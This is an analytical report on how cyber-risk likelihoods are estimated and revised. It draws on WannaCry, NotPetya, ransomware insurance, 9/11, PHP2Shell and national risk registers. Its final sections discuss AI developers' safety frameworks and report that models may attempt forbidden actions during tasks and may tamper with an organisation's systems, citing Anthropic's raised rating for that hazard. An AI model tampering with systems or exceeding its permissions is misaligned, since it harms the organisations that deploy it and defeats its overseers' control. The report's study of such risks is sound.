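Critics object that quantitative models make guesses look like measurements. The 3.3% chance that a ransomware attempt ends in payment is the product of six rough estimates, and the evidence doesn't justify the decimal place. A manager may trust the figure more than the word "unlikely", even when both rest on the same knowledge.

The methodology paper responds that a number can be proved wrong in a way that "significantly higher" cannot. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its authors have to review it. Explicit inputs also let critics identify the figure they dispute. As a small test, Murray and colleagues falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to an expert reviewer, and the reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because there was only one reviewer.

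The nuclear industry had the same dispute fifty years ago. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. It divided possible accidents into steps and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary suggested that reactor accidents were about as dangerous to the public as meteorites. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method in 1978 but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

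Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. American power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years in total, so the study's rate implied less than a 5% chance of a core melt by then. The accident was some evidence that that rate was too low. But the study had also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. After the accident, official investigators recommended using the method more widely.

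This history gives much stronger support for breaking a risk into explicit steps than for trusting the final number. Cyber risk models also have less evidence to draw on than nuclear ones. Nuclear engineers could count failures among thousands of similar valves and pumps, and those parts did not fail on purpose, whereas attackers look for a system's weakest point. Reporting delays also make cyber predictions slow to check, and AI keeps changing in the meantime.

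For one of the 100 firms, the evidence in the nine-combination example therefore supports a register score of 4 (a likelihood of 5–25%) rather than an entry of "16.7%". The entry should note that there is at least a one-in-five chance that the true likelihood is above 25%. The owner should also record the date and source of each multiplier, so that a reviewer who learns that attempts have risen ninefold can replace that input and recalculate the score.

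## Cases where likelihoods were left too low or raised too high

Assessors can seldom check a revised likelihood, because most assessment periods end without an attack of the kind being assessed. A few past cases have left enough evidence to judge. Health officials in 2017, insurers in 2019 and American aviation regulators before September 2001 all relied on an outdated picture of attackers. A US commission in 2008 and many security specialists in October 2026 expected attacks that did not come or came on a much smaller scale.

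An error in a likelihood matters only if a more accurate estimate would have changed what people did, and in several of these cases it might not have.

### The leak of April 2017

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack code written by the US National Security Agency. Some of it exploited the part of Windows that shares files within an organisation, so malware could spread between machines without anyone opening a file. The WannaCry ransomware used this code four weeks later, on 12 May, and the NotPetya worm used it after about ten weeks, on 27 June. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

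Few capability jumps have spread to other attackers so quickly. The leak let anyone download exploits that previously only the agency and whoever had obtained its code could use. Incident records did not show the change, because no major worm had appeared in the previous eight years.

WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England, although it was not aimed at Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) lists earlier warnings to officials and to the trusts that run hospitals.

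| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Government tells trusts to plan their move away from Windows XP, an old system that Microsoft no longer supports |
| July 2016 | Two official reviews warn that attacks could cut off access to patient records |
| October 2016 | Ransomware at one trust leads it to cancel 2,800 appointments |
| 17 March 2017 | NHS Digital, the service's IT body, asks trusts to install a new Microsoft patch |
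| 28 April 2017 | NHS Digital repeats the request, two weeks after the leak |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry strikes |
| July 2017 | The Department of Health formally answers the 2016 reviews |

The Department's preparations suggest that it expected attacks on one trust at a time. It had a plan for a cyber attack but had not tested it locally, and the NHS had never rehearsed for a national one. When WannaCry struck, local staff reported it to several different organisations, including the police, and at first it was unclear who was in charge.

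WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 trusts and locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but were still affected, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems while waiting for central advice. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No organisation reported harm to a patient or paid the ransom. The Department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million.

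These losses could easily have been greater. On the evening of 12 May a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the malware, which stopped it from locking more devices. Of the 34 trusts that lost access, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes were hit earlier in the day. Halstead and Righetti describe the kill switch as accidental and think worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. An assessor who used WannaCry's actual cost to predict the cost of the next worm would be assuming similar luck.

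### The patch that trusts already had

The ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, who called WannaCry "relatively unsophisticated" and said basic IT security could have prevented it. If he was right, the NHS failed to act, and a better likelihood estimate would have made little difference.

Much of the evidence supports him. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had issued the patch in March, so trusts had eight weeks to install it. Old equipment was a smaller part of the problem, as only about 5% of NHS devices still ran Windows XP. Even a trust with unpatched machines could have kept WannaCry out by managing its firewalls properly. Trusts could have taken these measures without knowing how likely a worm was.

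The objection is weaker for the national bodies. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the cyber security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. If those 88 were a random sample, officials could have been 95% confident that more than 96% of all trusts would fail. They had good evidence that an attack would succeed in many places, and after 14 April they also knew that powerful attack code was freely available. Together, these facts justified raising the likelihood estimate at least two weeks before the first infection.

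A higher estimate might also have helped trusts that could not act on every security alert at once to decide which was most urgent. NHS Digital issued 39 alerts between March and May 2017, about three a week. Installing a patch can mean taking clinical machines out of use, and some scanners had Windows XP built in, so only the manufacturer could update them.

The response on the day of the attack is the best evidence that beliefs about likelihood made a difference. Until then, the Department had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed the alerts. On 12 May, NHS Digital and NHS England set one up within hours and asked trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch. They could have done the same in late April. That would have shown officials where the patch was missing, though it might not have been enough, because NHS Digital had no power to make a trust repair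 its systems.

### NotPetya after the warning

The leaked code was well known by late June, but NotPetya still caused about ten times as much damage as WannaCry. The March patch alone did not stop it, because once NotPetya had infected one machine, it could collect passwords from that machine's memory and use them to log in to others, including patched ones. A firm that had raised its likelihood estimate after WannaCry would have been wrong to lower it again when it finished its repairs.

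Many firms also misjudged who might attack them. The attackers behind NotPetya aimed it at Ukraine and spread it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, but it reached multinational companies that had offices there. Maersk, a Danish shipping company, lost $200–300 million. Few people had a motive to wipe Maersk's computers, so an estimate based on intent would have been low, but the company was exposed through its network connections to a country under attack. For a worm, the attempt rate has to include attacks on other organisations that might spread to the firm.

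### Ransomware and the price of insurance

Insurers depend on likelihood estimates more directly than hospitals do, because a wrong estimate soon costs them money. Until 2019 they priced cyber policies mainly on past claims, many of which concerned stolen personal records or small ransoms. Then criminals began attacking larger organisations and demanding far more. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that the average payment rose from about $13,000 in early 2019 to about $234,000 in the third quarter of 2020. In late 2019, gangs also began to steal data before encrypting it, which gave even victims with good backups a reason to pay.

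The warnings were public. Coveware published its figures every quarter, and in 2019 ransomware disrupted the city of Baltimore and more than 20 towns in Texas. But the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which collects data from American regulators, found that the leading cyber insurers' average loss ratio rose from about 45% in 2019 to about 67% in 2020 and was still at about that level in 2021.

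An insurer also pays commissions, staff and other costs. If those take up 30% of premiums, a rise in the loss ratio from 45% to 67% cuts the profit from 25% of premiums to 3%. Some insurers did much worse than this average and lost money.

If losses had stayed at their 2020 level, insurers would have needed to raise premiums by 49% (67/45 − 1) to return to the 2019 loss ratio. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that most brokers in an industry survey had seen their clients' prices rise by only 10–30% in late 2020. The insurance broker Marsh put the increase for its American clients at 130% in the year to the last quarter of 2021. The largest price rises therefore came roughly two years after ransom payments began to climb.

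Annual contracts explain part of the delay. If policies come up for renewal evenly through the year and an insurer raises its prices on 1 January, only half of the premium it earns that year is at the new price. The other half comes from policies it sold before the change, and it can't collect more from those customers even if it already knows the old price was too low.

Competition probably also discouraged insurers from raising prices. An insurer that raised its prices by half in 2019 would have been right about the risk but would have lost customers to rivals who still trusted the old claims data. A register's owner may face a similar problem when one department raises its likelihoods and has to pay for repairs while the others leave theirs unchanged.

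Insurers changed their terms as well as their prices. Many refused to cover firms that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Others capped what they would pay for ransomware. Such conditions can reduce the probability that an attack succeeds, whereas a higher price only compensates the insurer for the risk. By 2022 the loss ratio had fallen back to roughly its 2019 level, and in 2023 prices began to fall. Better security among customers and the war in Ukraine, which disrupted some gangs, may have contributed.

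Insurance is the clearest case in which a better estimate would have changed decisions. Even an insurer afraid to be the only one raising prices could have asked for multi-factor authentication a year earlier. But a likelihood score would have captured only part of the rise in losses, because much of it came from costlier incidents rather than more frequent ones.

### Hijackers who did not want to negotiate

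The attacks of 11 September 2001 reflected a change in hijackers' tactics and intent, not a jump in technical capability. The hijackers had small knives, of a kind that passengers could probably have carried on board legally, and some of them had taken flying lessons, but neither the knives nor the lessons were new.

According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved a "Common Strategy", based on decades of hijackings, that taught crews to accommodate hijackers' demands, land the aircraft safely and let the authorities take over. The strategy assumed that hijackers wanted something they could bargain for, such as asylum or the release of prisoners. One FAA official told the Commission that suicide "wasn't in the game plan". Past hijackings supported the approach, because the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully.

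Earlier plots had given warning of suicide hijackings. In 1994 hijackers seized an Air France plane in Algiers, reportedly meaning to blow it up over Paris or crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 a captured conspirator in the Philippines told investigators about an idea to fly a plane into CIA headquarters. In August 1999 FAA analysts considered a "suicide hijacking operation", the kind of attack that later happened. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for prisoners, which the analysts still assumed hijackers wanted to do.

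A low probability should have been enough to change the procedures. Suppose that resisting hijackers costs five extra lives on average if they want to negotiate, but saves 500 if they mean to crash the plane into a city. If p is the share of hijackings that are suicidal, resistance saves more lives when

500p > 5(1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show why "unlikely" was not a good enough answer. An assessor who put the share at 3% would have agreed with the FAA's analysts that a suicide hijacking was unlikely and still have wanted different training for crews.

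The four hijackings of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Hijackers took control of the fourth plane, United 93, at 9:28 in the morning. Its passengers revised the assumption that hijackers would land the plane after they learned by telephone that other planes had hit the World Trade Center. They attacked the hijackers at 9:57, and six minutes later the plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania, short of its target. The government took longer to respond. Congress passed a new aviation security law in November 2001, and the FAA gave airlines until April 2003 to fit stronger cockpit doors.

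A better estimate would probably have changed crew training, which was cheap, but it is less certain that it would have changed anything expensive. Airlines had long resisted measures that raised costs or delayed flights, and no US airliner had been hijacked for about ten years. A commission on aviation security, set up in 1996 and led by Vice President Al Gore, had focused on bombs and had not mentioned suicide hijackings.

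### The 2008 forecast

In December 2008 a commission created by the US Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commission believed that, unless governments acted decisively and urgently, terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

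The Commission based its forecast mainly on capability. Biotechnology was spreading, more people knew how to handle dangerous microbes, and al-Qaeda had tried to obtain biological weapons. The forecast was also meant to prompt action, which gave the Commission a reason to be emphatic.

No terrorist attack of the kind most readers would have imagined took place by the deadline. But the forecast set no minimum number of deaths, so it is harder to settle whether it was wrong. In April 2013 somebody mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator. Nobody died, but a generous reader could count the letters as a biological attack. In August 2013 sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, so most definitions of terrorism would exclude the attack.

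The vague wording also greatly affects the base rate. Four well-known attacks with biological or chemical agents took place between 1984 and 2008: a religious group's salmonella poisonings in Oregon, two sarin attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the American anthrax letters of 2001. That is 0.16 a year, which gives a 55% chance of at least one more in five years. On this loose definition, "more likely than not" fairly summarized the record without assuming any jump in capability.

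However, none of the four killed 100 people. When a record contains no events, statisticians sometimes count half an event to avoid a rate of zero. Half an event in 25 years is 0.02 a year, or a 10% chance over five years. If read as a prediction of mass deaths, the forecast was therefore more than five times this simple base rate.

The absence of an attack is only weak evidence against the higher figure, so one deadline is not enough to conclude that a forecast of this kind was badly wrong. Five years without an attack had a probability of 45% if the true chance of an attack was 55%, and 90% if it was 10%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should afterwards give the higher one a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.90), or 33%.

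The Commission's defenders can also point out that the word "unless" made its warning conditional, and that governments did act. In 2009 the Obama administration published a strategy against biological threats, and in 2010 it held an international summit on nuclear security. But the Commission did not think this was enough, and in January 2010 it gave the US government a failing grade for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. It is therefore hard for its defenders to argue that these preparations explain why the attack did not come.

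A lower estimate might not have changed policy much. A 10% chance of a biological attack with mass casualties would still have justified vaccines, disease surveillance and better laboratory security, and several of these measures also help against natural epidemics. Much of the spending had already begun after the anthrax letters, so any waste caused by the 2008 forecast alone was probably modest. Nobody formally revised the estimate. The Commission closed in 2010, more than three years before the deadline, and left no one responsible for checking the forecast.

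### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. Many specialists expected criminals to break into websites on a huge scale.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a case where the likelihood of exploitation had been estimated too low. Researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with some help from AI, developed working exploits. A flaw that had looked harmless for two years became critical, although the software had not changed. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and large hosting companies received the fixes before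 the public did.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches were released. Those attackers had either learned of the flaws or found them independently. Mass activity began soon after the patches came out. On that first day, PwnDefend (2026), in *How likely is successful mass exploitation of PHP2SHELL?*, treated the situation as a high alert without active exploitation, and asked separately whether attackers would try on a large scale and whether their attempts would work reliably.

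Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. The next day, the developer Lucas Luitjes explained why in *I want my Wednesday back*. An attacker had to match the exact version and set-up of each server, which could take days of conspicuous guessing on a busy website. Luitjes agreed that the flaws were critical but objected to security vendors who had told people to patch within 15 minutes.

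GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) gives the clearest figures. GreyNoise runs sensors, some of them deliberately vulnerable, that record attacks on the internet. By the evening of 28 October they had recorded 209,276 attempts, and two had succeeded, or about one in 105,000. Both came from the same address. The success rate against vulnerable machines alone was probably higher, since some attempts may have reached sensors that could not be exploited. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported at least six successes by the next day.

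A careful attacker did much better in a campaign that Greig describes and that the security firm Dream attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls connected to the internet, narrowed it to 240 by country and software version, and used an exploit written for that product. They compromised 24 of the 240, or one in ten. On 22 of these, they only left themselves a way back in. The other two belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where they also collected passwords and private keys. Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, counts 25 compromised firewalls and identifies the manufacturer as Palo Alto Networks, which confirmed attacks on a small number of customers.

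The two success rates imply very different likelihoods for different register entries, although they are not strictly comparable because one is per attempt and the other per target. An estimate for "criminals deface our website" that rose to "almost certain" on 21 October was far too high. The estimate for "a state breaks into our network through a device at its edge" may have needed to rise and stay high. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports another such case, in which attackers reached password data at a European government body and showed signs of using AI agents.

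Assessors who lowered their estimates after five quiet days were acting on an incomplete record. On 26 October the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of any breach. The next day Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, reported that the US cyber agency had confirmed exploitation but that the feared mass exploitation had not yet happened. Most of the firewall attacks had already taken place on 23 and 24 October, but they became public only on the 29th.

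Later accounts still describe limited attacks. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 30 October that no site using WordPress, a popular publishing system written in PHP, had been compromised, although more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially affected. In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened a similar route. On 3 December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) still asked whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that mass exploitation had not followed.

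The damage may have been limited because people patched in time or because the flaws were hard to exploit, and Whittaker credits both. The sensor data fit the second explanation better for the first week, because attackers also failed against unpatched machines. Sanabria also thought that none of the public exploits worked. Patching may matter more over the following months, as attackers improve their methods and the remaining unpatched systems become easier to find.

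In response to the alarm, banks in Japan went offline, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Whether that was excessive depends on what each measure cost. Suppose a break-in would cost a firm £2 million, closing its website for a day would cost £50,000, and an emergency patch would cost £5,000 in staff time. If either measure would prevent the break-in, closing the site is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day is above 2.5%, and patching is worthwhile when it is above 0.25%. A firm that put the chance at 1% should have patched at once and kept its site open.

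With a better estimate on 21 October, some organisations would therefore have avoided a shutdown, but they should still have patched. Sanabria hoped that security teams had at least gained the support they needed for urgent repairs because of the hype. That support is a real benefit, though it may shrink if managers remember the episode as a false alarm.

### Warnings that nobody investigates

These cases are not a fair sample of past estimates. Governments hold inquiries into disasters, so errors that left a likelihood too low are well documented. When an organisation raises a likelihood, spends money and sees no attack, there is usually no inquiry and often no record. The 2008 forecast and the PHP flaws are exceptions because both were unusually public.

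An example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose organisations receive 100 warnings about new kinds of attack over ten years, 10 of them right and 90 wrong, and ignore half of each group.

| | Ignored | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Warning was right | 5 disasters | 5 attacks prevented |
| Warning was wrong | 45 quiet outcomes | 45 quiet outcomes |

Ignoring 45 of the 50 warnings did no harm, but investigators study the five disasters and find an ignored warning behind each. Someone who reads only their reports will conclude that ignoring a warning usually ends badly. The reports don't show how reliable warnings are, and reliability is one of the factors people already neglect in experiments on system neglect. Ignoring the warnings may still have been a mistake, because five disasters could do far more harm than acting on all 50 warnings.

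The opposite error is to assume that a warning was a false alarm whenever no attack follows. Organisations acted on 50 warnings and saw no attack after any of them, but in five cases their action had prevented one. An accountant reviewing the spending afterwards would find it hard to tell those five cases from the 45 false alarms.

The NHS case is a rare one in which some of the missing warnings are visible. Of the 39 alerts that NHS Digital issued between March and May 2017, the National Audit Office identifies two that asked trusts to install the patch against WannaCry. Those two stand out in hindsight, but to an IT manager in April they were part of a steady stream of alerts, most of which did not precede a national emergency. The 9/11 Commission recognised the same problem and cited the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who found that it was much easier to tell the relevant signs from the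 irrelevant ones after the attack on Pearl Harbor than before it.

Deliberately vulnerable decoy machines can help distinguish a prevented attack from a false alarm. If attackers compromise the decoys while patched machines stay safe, the warning was right and the patch worked. If most of the decoys survive too, as GreyNoise's did in October, the threat was smaller than people feared, at least for ordinary targets at that time.

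A register's owner can also keep a list of every warning that led to a review, including those that came to nothing, with the probability assigned to each, the money spent and the outcome. The list takes time to become informative. If an organisation rates 20 independent warnings at 10% each and the ratings are correct, there is still a 12% chance that no attack follows any of them. With 50 such warnings, that chance falls to about 0.5%, so if no attack followed, the owner would have good reason to think that 10% was too high or that the organisation's precautions were working.

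## How governments, companies and AI developers have revised their ratings

Public bodies warned repeatedly in 2026 that AI had made older estimates of cyber risk unreliable, but they were much less specific about what the new estimates should be.

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) said in a joint statement that assumptions about cyber risk become outdated within months. They predicted that the most advanced AI models would exceed industry's expectations, and told boards to stop treating cyber risk as a purely technical matter. They recommended connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates faster, dealing with unsupported systems, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing the response to an attack.

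The agencies gave no probabilities and didn't name any register entries that should change, but their advice still helps identify which parts of an estimate to examine. The first four measures mainly lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, while rehearsals mainly limit the damage. An organisation that can't yet carry out the first four can expect attempts against it to become more likely to succeed as attackers' tools improve.

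The statement came before any visible rise in attacks. In September, when there was still no comparable rise, Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expected AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, Martin reported. An assessor who accepts his argument has a reason to raise a likelihood estimate before the incident count rises.

### The UK register: old scores and new entries

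The UK government published its 2026 National Risk Register on 14 July, three weeks after the Five Eyes statement. It added seven risks, including three kinds of cyber attack, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). The table compares the main cyber entries with those in the government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). The scores for the new attacks come from Infosecurity Magazine.

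| Entry | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks on infrastructure (combined) | 5–25%, moderate impact | 5–25%, moderate impact |
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | not listed | 5–25%, moderate impact |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | not listed | 5–25%, moderate impact |
| Cyber attack on police systems | not listed | 5–25%, moderate impact |
| Widespread digital failure | not listed | 5–25%, significant impact |

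The one cyber score that appears on both matrices did not change. The other four entries are new, and the government had published no earlier scores for them, so they are not evidence that any risk became more likely. The government added the water scenario after reported attacks on the water sector, and the digital failure scenario after the global IT outage of 2024.

A reader who counts entries could still conclude that the danger had grown sharply. If three independent attacks each have a 5–25% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is between 14% and 58%. But that combined chance depends on both what attackers can do and how finely the government divides its scenarios.

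In its guide to the register, the UK government notes that AI can automate cyber attacks, make them faster and lower the barrier to entry. The combined likelihood may have risen within its band, for example from 6% to 24%, or better defences may have offset the new tools. Averaging could also have hidden a change. If all nine scenarios averaged into the combined point in 2023 had scored 4, five of them would have had to rise to 5 before the average rounded up to 5.

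General reluctance to change scores is a weaker explanation, because the ratings for another attack did change between the two editions. The likelihood of a medium-scale attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials fell from 5–25% to 1–5%, while its impact rose from moderate to significant. The previous edition had changed less. Only two of the eleven rows in its table of changes since August 2023 record a new likelihood score. Conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3, and disruption to oil trade routes rose from 2 to 3. Two more rows record rewritten scenarios for cyber attacks on health care and transport.

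According to Martin, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said in November that the threat came from long-tolerated flaws that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, and that AI had not created new ways to attack. If he is right, most of the increase in likelihood belongs to scenarios already in risk registers, which is a reason to rescore those entries.

The government also deals with AI through a separate process. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Jarvis (2026) was asked whether the next register would include a loss of control over AI. He said that the 2025 register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that the government assesses separately from sudden emergencies, and that the government keeps all the register's risks under review. This does not commit anyone to a date or a threshold. The procedure behind the 2026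 register is firmer because it requires risk owners to show, at every update, how chronic risks such as AI affect their risks. The owner of a cyber entry must therefore consider AI, but only once an update has begun.

### Reopening accepted risks

The NCSC issued its advice of 1 December because two AI models had defeated AISI's hardened test network. KBY Technologies reports that the agency told organisations to reconsider risks they had accepted as manageable and any analysis from 2025 or earlier. The agency expects downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027. It wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, and to replace or disconnect any that they cannot scan, patch or monitor.

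An accepted risk is one that an organisation has decided to live with, usually because its score is low, so there may be nobody working to reduce it. The owner can calculate which of these decisions a capability jump would overturn first. Suppose a firm accepts any attack with less than a 5% chance over two years. An entry at 4% reaches that limit if the rate of successful attacks rises by 26%, an entry at 2% if the rate rises about 2.5-fold, and an entry at 1% if it rises about fivefold. The owner could write these multipliers beside the accepted risks and start with the lowest.

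The NCSC's cut-off date is a crude test, because an analysis from February 2026 passes it even though its assessors could not have known about Mythos. Asking which AI capabilities the assessors considered would be more accurate.

A list of product names would not answer that question either. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both of AISI's older networks in May was newer than the one tested in April, and AISI warns that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release. Organizations that review their risk registers when test results are published would have caught the improvement, but those that wait for a developer to announce a new model would have missed it.

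### What the standards ask for

The main standards for managing cyber risk require organisations to keep their assessments current but mostly let them decide when to update. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) makes maintenance the last of four steps, after preparing for, conducting and communicating the assessment. The organisation should decide at the start how long its results will remain usable and what would make them invalid. It then monitors the factors behind the risk and updates the assessment when they change. NIST gives the example of an assessment that supports one technical decision, which may be useful only until the product's next release.

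NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2020), or IR 8286, describes key risk indicators as early signals of rising exposure. It also describes a more detailed record behind each risk register entry, which can include the dates of the last and next assessments. An organization should therefore be able to bring the next assessment forward when an indicator shows rising exposure.

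The international standard ISO/IEC 27005, revised in 2022, describes two cycles. In the strategic cycle, an organisation reconsiders its overall situation, including who might attack it and why, over longer periods or after major changes. In the shorter operational cycle, it reassesses detailed attack scenarios. The standard also cautions that threats and likelihoods can change abruptly without any sign, as they can when attacker capability jumps. Its companion ISO/IEC 27001, against which auditors certify organisations, requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur.

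The phrase "significant changes" is ambiguous. A hospital that has bought no equipment and altered no software could reasonably tell an auditor that nothing significant had changed, even in a month when attackers gained a powerful new tool. The hospital can remove the ambiguity by writing an observable trigger, a responsible person and a deadline into the register entry, for example: "If an independent tester reports that a freely downloadable AI model has taken over a defended network, the head of security reassesses this entry within 14 days."

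A fixed review interval is still useful in case nobody notices the trigger. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires organisations to review certain risk analyses at least once every 12 months. If a jump can come at any time, organisations that review yearly will find it after six months on average, and those that review quarterly after six weeks. On AISI's February estimate, the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would grow almost sixfold between yearly reviews and by a factor of about 1.6 between quarterly ones. More frequent reviews take more staff time, so an organisation might reserve them for the entries that depend most on attackers' skill.

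### How often companies revise

There is little evidence on how often companies change a likelihood estimate between scheduled reviews. Surveys tend to measure whether an organisation assesses its risks at all. In the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024*, 31% of businesses, and 72% of large ones, reported a cyber risk assessment in the previous 12 months. More than a quarter of large businesses therefore had no assessment from the past year to revise. The survey also predates the AI models of 2026, and it does not distinguish firms that assess their risks once a year from those that update their assessments every week.

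Companies listed on American stock exchanges publish more detailed records. They describe their main risks in annual reports, and most must disclose material changes in quarterly reports. A researcher could compare filings from before and after April 2026 to see which companies reported a greater cyber risk. But lawyers help write these passages, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and the passages rarely contain probabilities. So a new paragraph about AI would be weak evidence that the company had changed a score in its own risk register.

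An organisation can measure its own record more directly by dating every reassessment, including those that leave the score unchanged. Suppose a register has 40 cyber entries and no likelihood changed between April and December 2026. Without the dates, an auditor can't tell whether the register's owner examined all 40 and found good reasons to keep the scores, or never looked at them.

### Attackers, customers and the models themselves

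Like other companies, an AI developer has to estimate how likely it is to be attacked by outsiders, who may try to steal its models or data. It also has to estimate how often customers will misuse its products and how often its models will cause harm on their own, and each of these three estimates requires different evidence.

The developer has to infer how often outsiders will attack, as any company does. It can observe some of the misuse by customers, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts it banned. How often its own models try something forbidden depends on how likely they are to try it in each task and how many tasks the developer gives them. A model that tries something forbidden in one task out of a million will do so about ten times a day if it performs ten million tasks a day. The developer can reduce that number by retraining the model or using it less, but it has no such control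 over how often a foreign intelligence service attacks.

Most developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds instead of estimating these rates. They describe a capability that would make a model dangerous, specify tests for it, and require stronger safeguards once a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model "High" for cyber security if the model removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The first version, from 2023, had four grades, from Low to Critical, of which the 2025 version kept only High and Critical.

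The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". A model reaches the cyber level if it would help with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. Expected harm depends partly on likelihood, but Google attaches no number to that likelihood. In practice, the company relies on tests with a lower alert threshold, which give it some warning before a model reaches the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in 2025, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level.

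### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, defend a compromise between risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold directly sets how much danger is acceptable, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given number of deaths. They consider risk thresholds more principled, but think current AI risk estimates are too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model. They recommend using these estimates to help choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

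The approach has clear advantages after a capability jump because a test can produce a result before anyone has been harmed, and the developer commits in advance to how it will respond. The developer can also act on incomplete evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed a threshold for help with biological weapons. Anthropic did not have to establish that the model had passed the threshold or estimate the probability of an attack.

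The drawback of a threshold is that it leaves out most of the formula for likelihood, including the number of attackers. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a test attack. Model A succeeds 45% of the time, and 1,000 would-be attackers can download it. Model B succeeds 60% of the time, but only 10 attackers can get around its safeguards. Only Model B crosses the threshold, but if each attacker tries once and real targets are as vulnerable as the test, Model A leads to about 450 successful attacks and Model B to 6.

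Broad categories can also hide large changes, much as the top band of the UK scale does. Unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra could take over AISI's hardest network, but both models could belong in a category defined by attacks on "reasonably" defended targets. A bank needs the test results as well, because the category alone would give it no reason to revise its register.

### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

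Anthropic publishes risk ratings as well as capability thresholds. It distinguishes catastrophic harms (Threat Model 1), such as AI helping to develop a biological weapon, from smaller hazards (Threat Model 2), such as AI models tampering with an organisation's systems or decision-making. In August 2026, it raised its rating for the smaller hazards from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes the 186-page report in which the change appeared.

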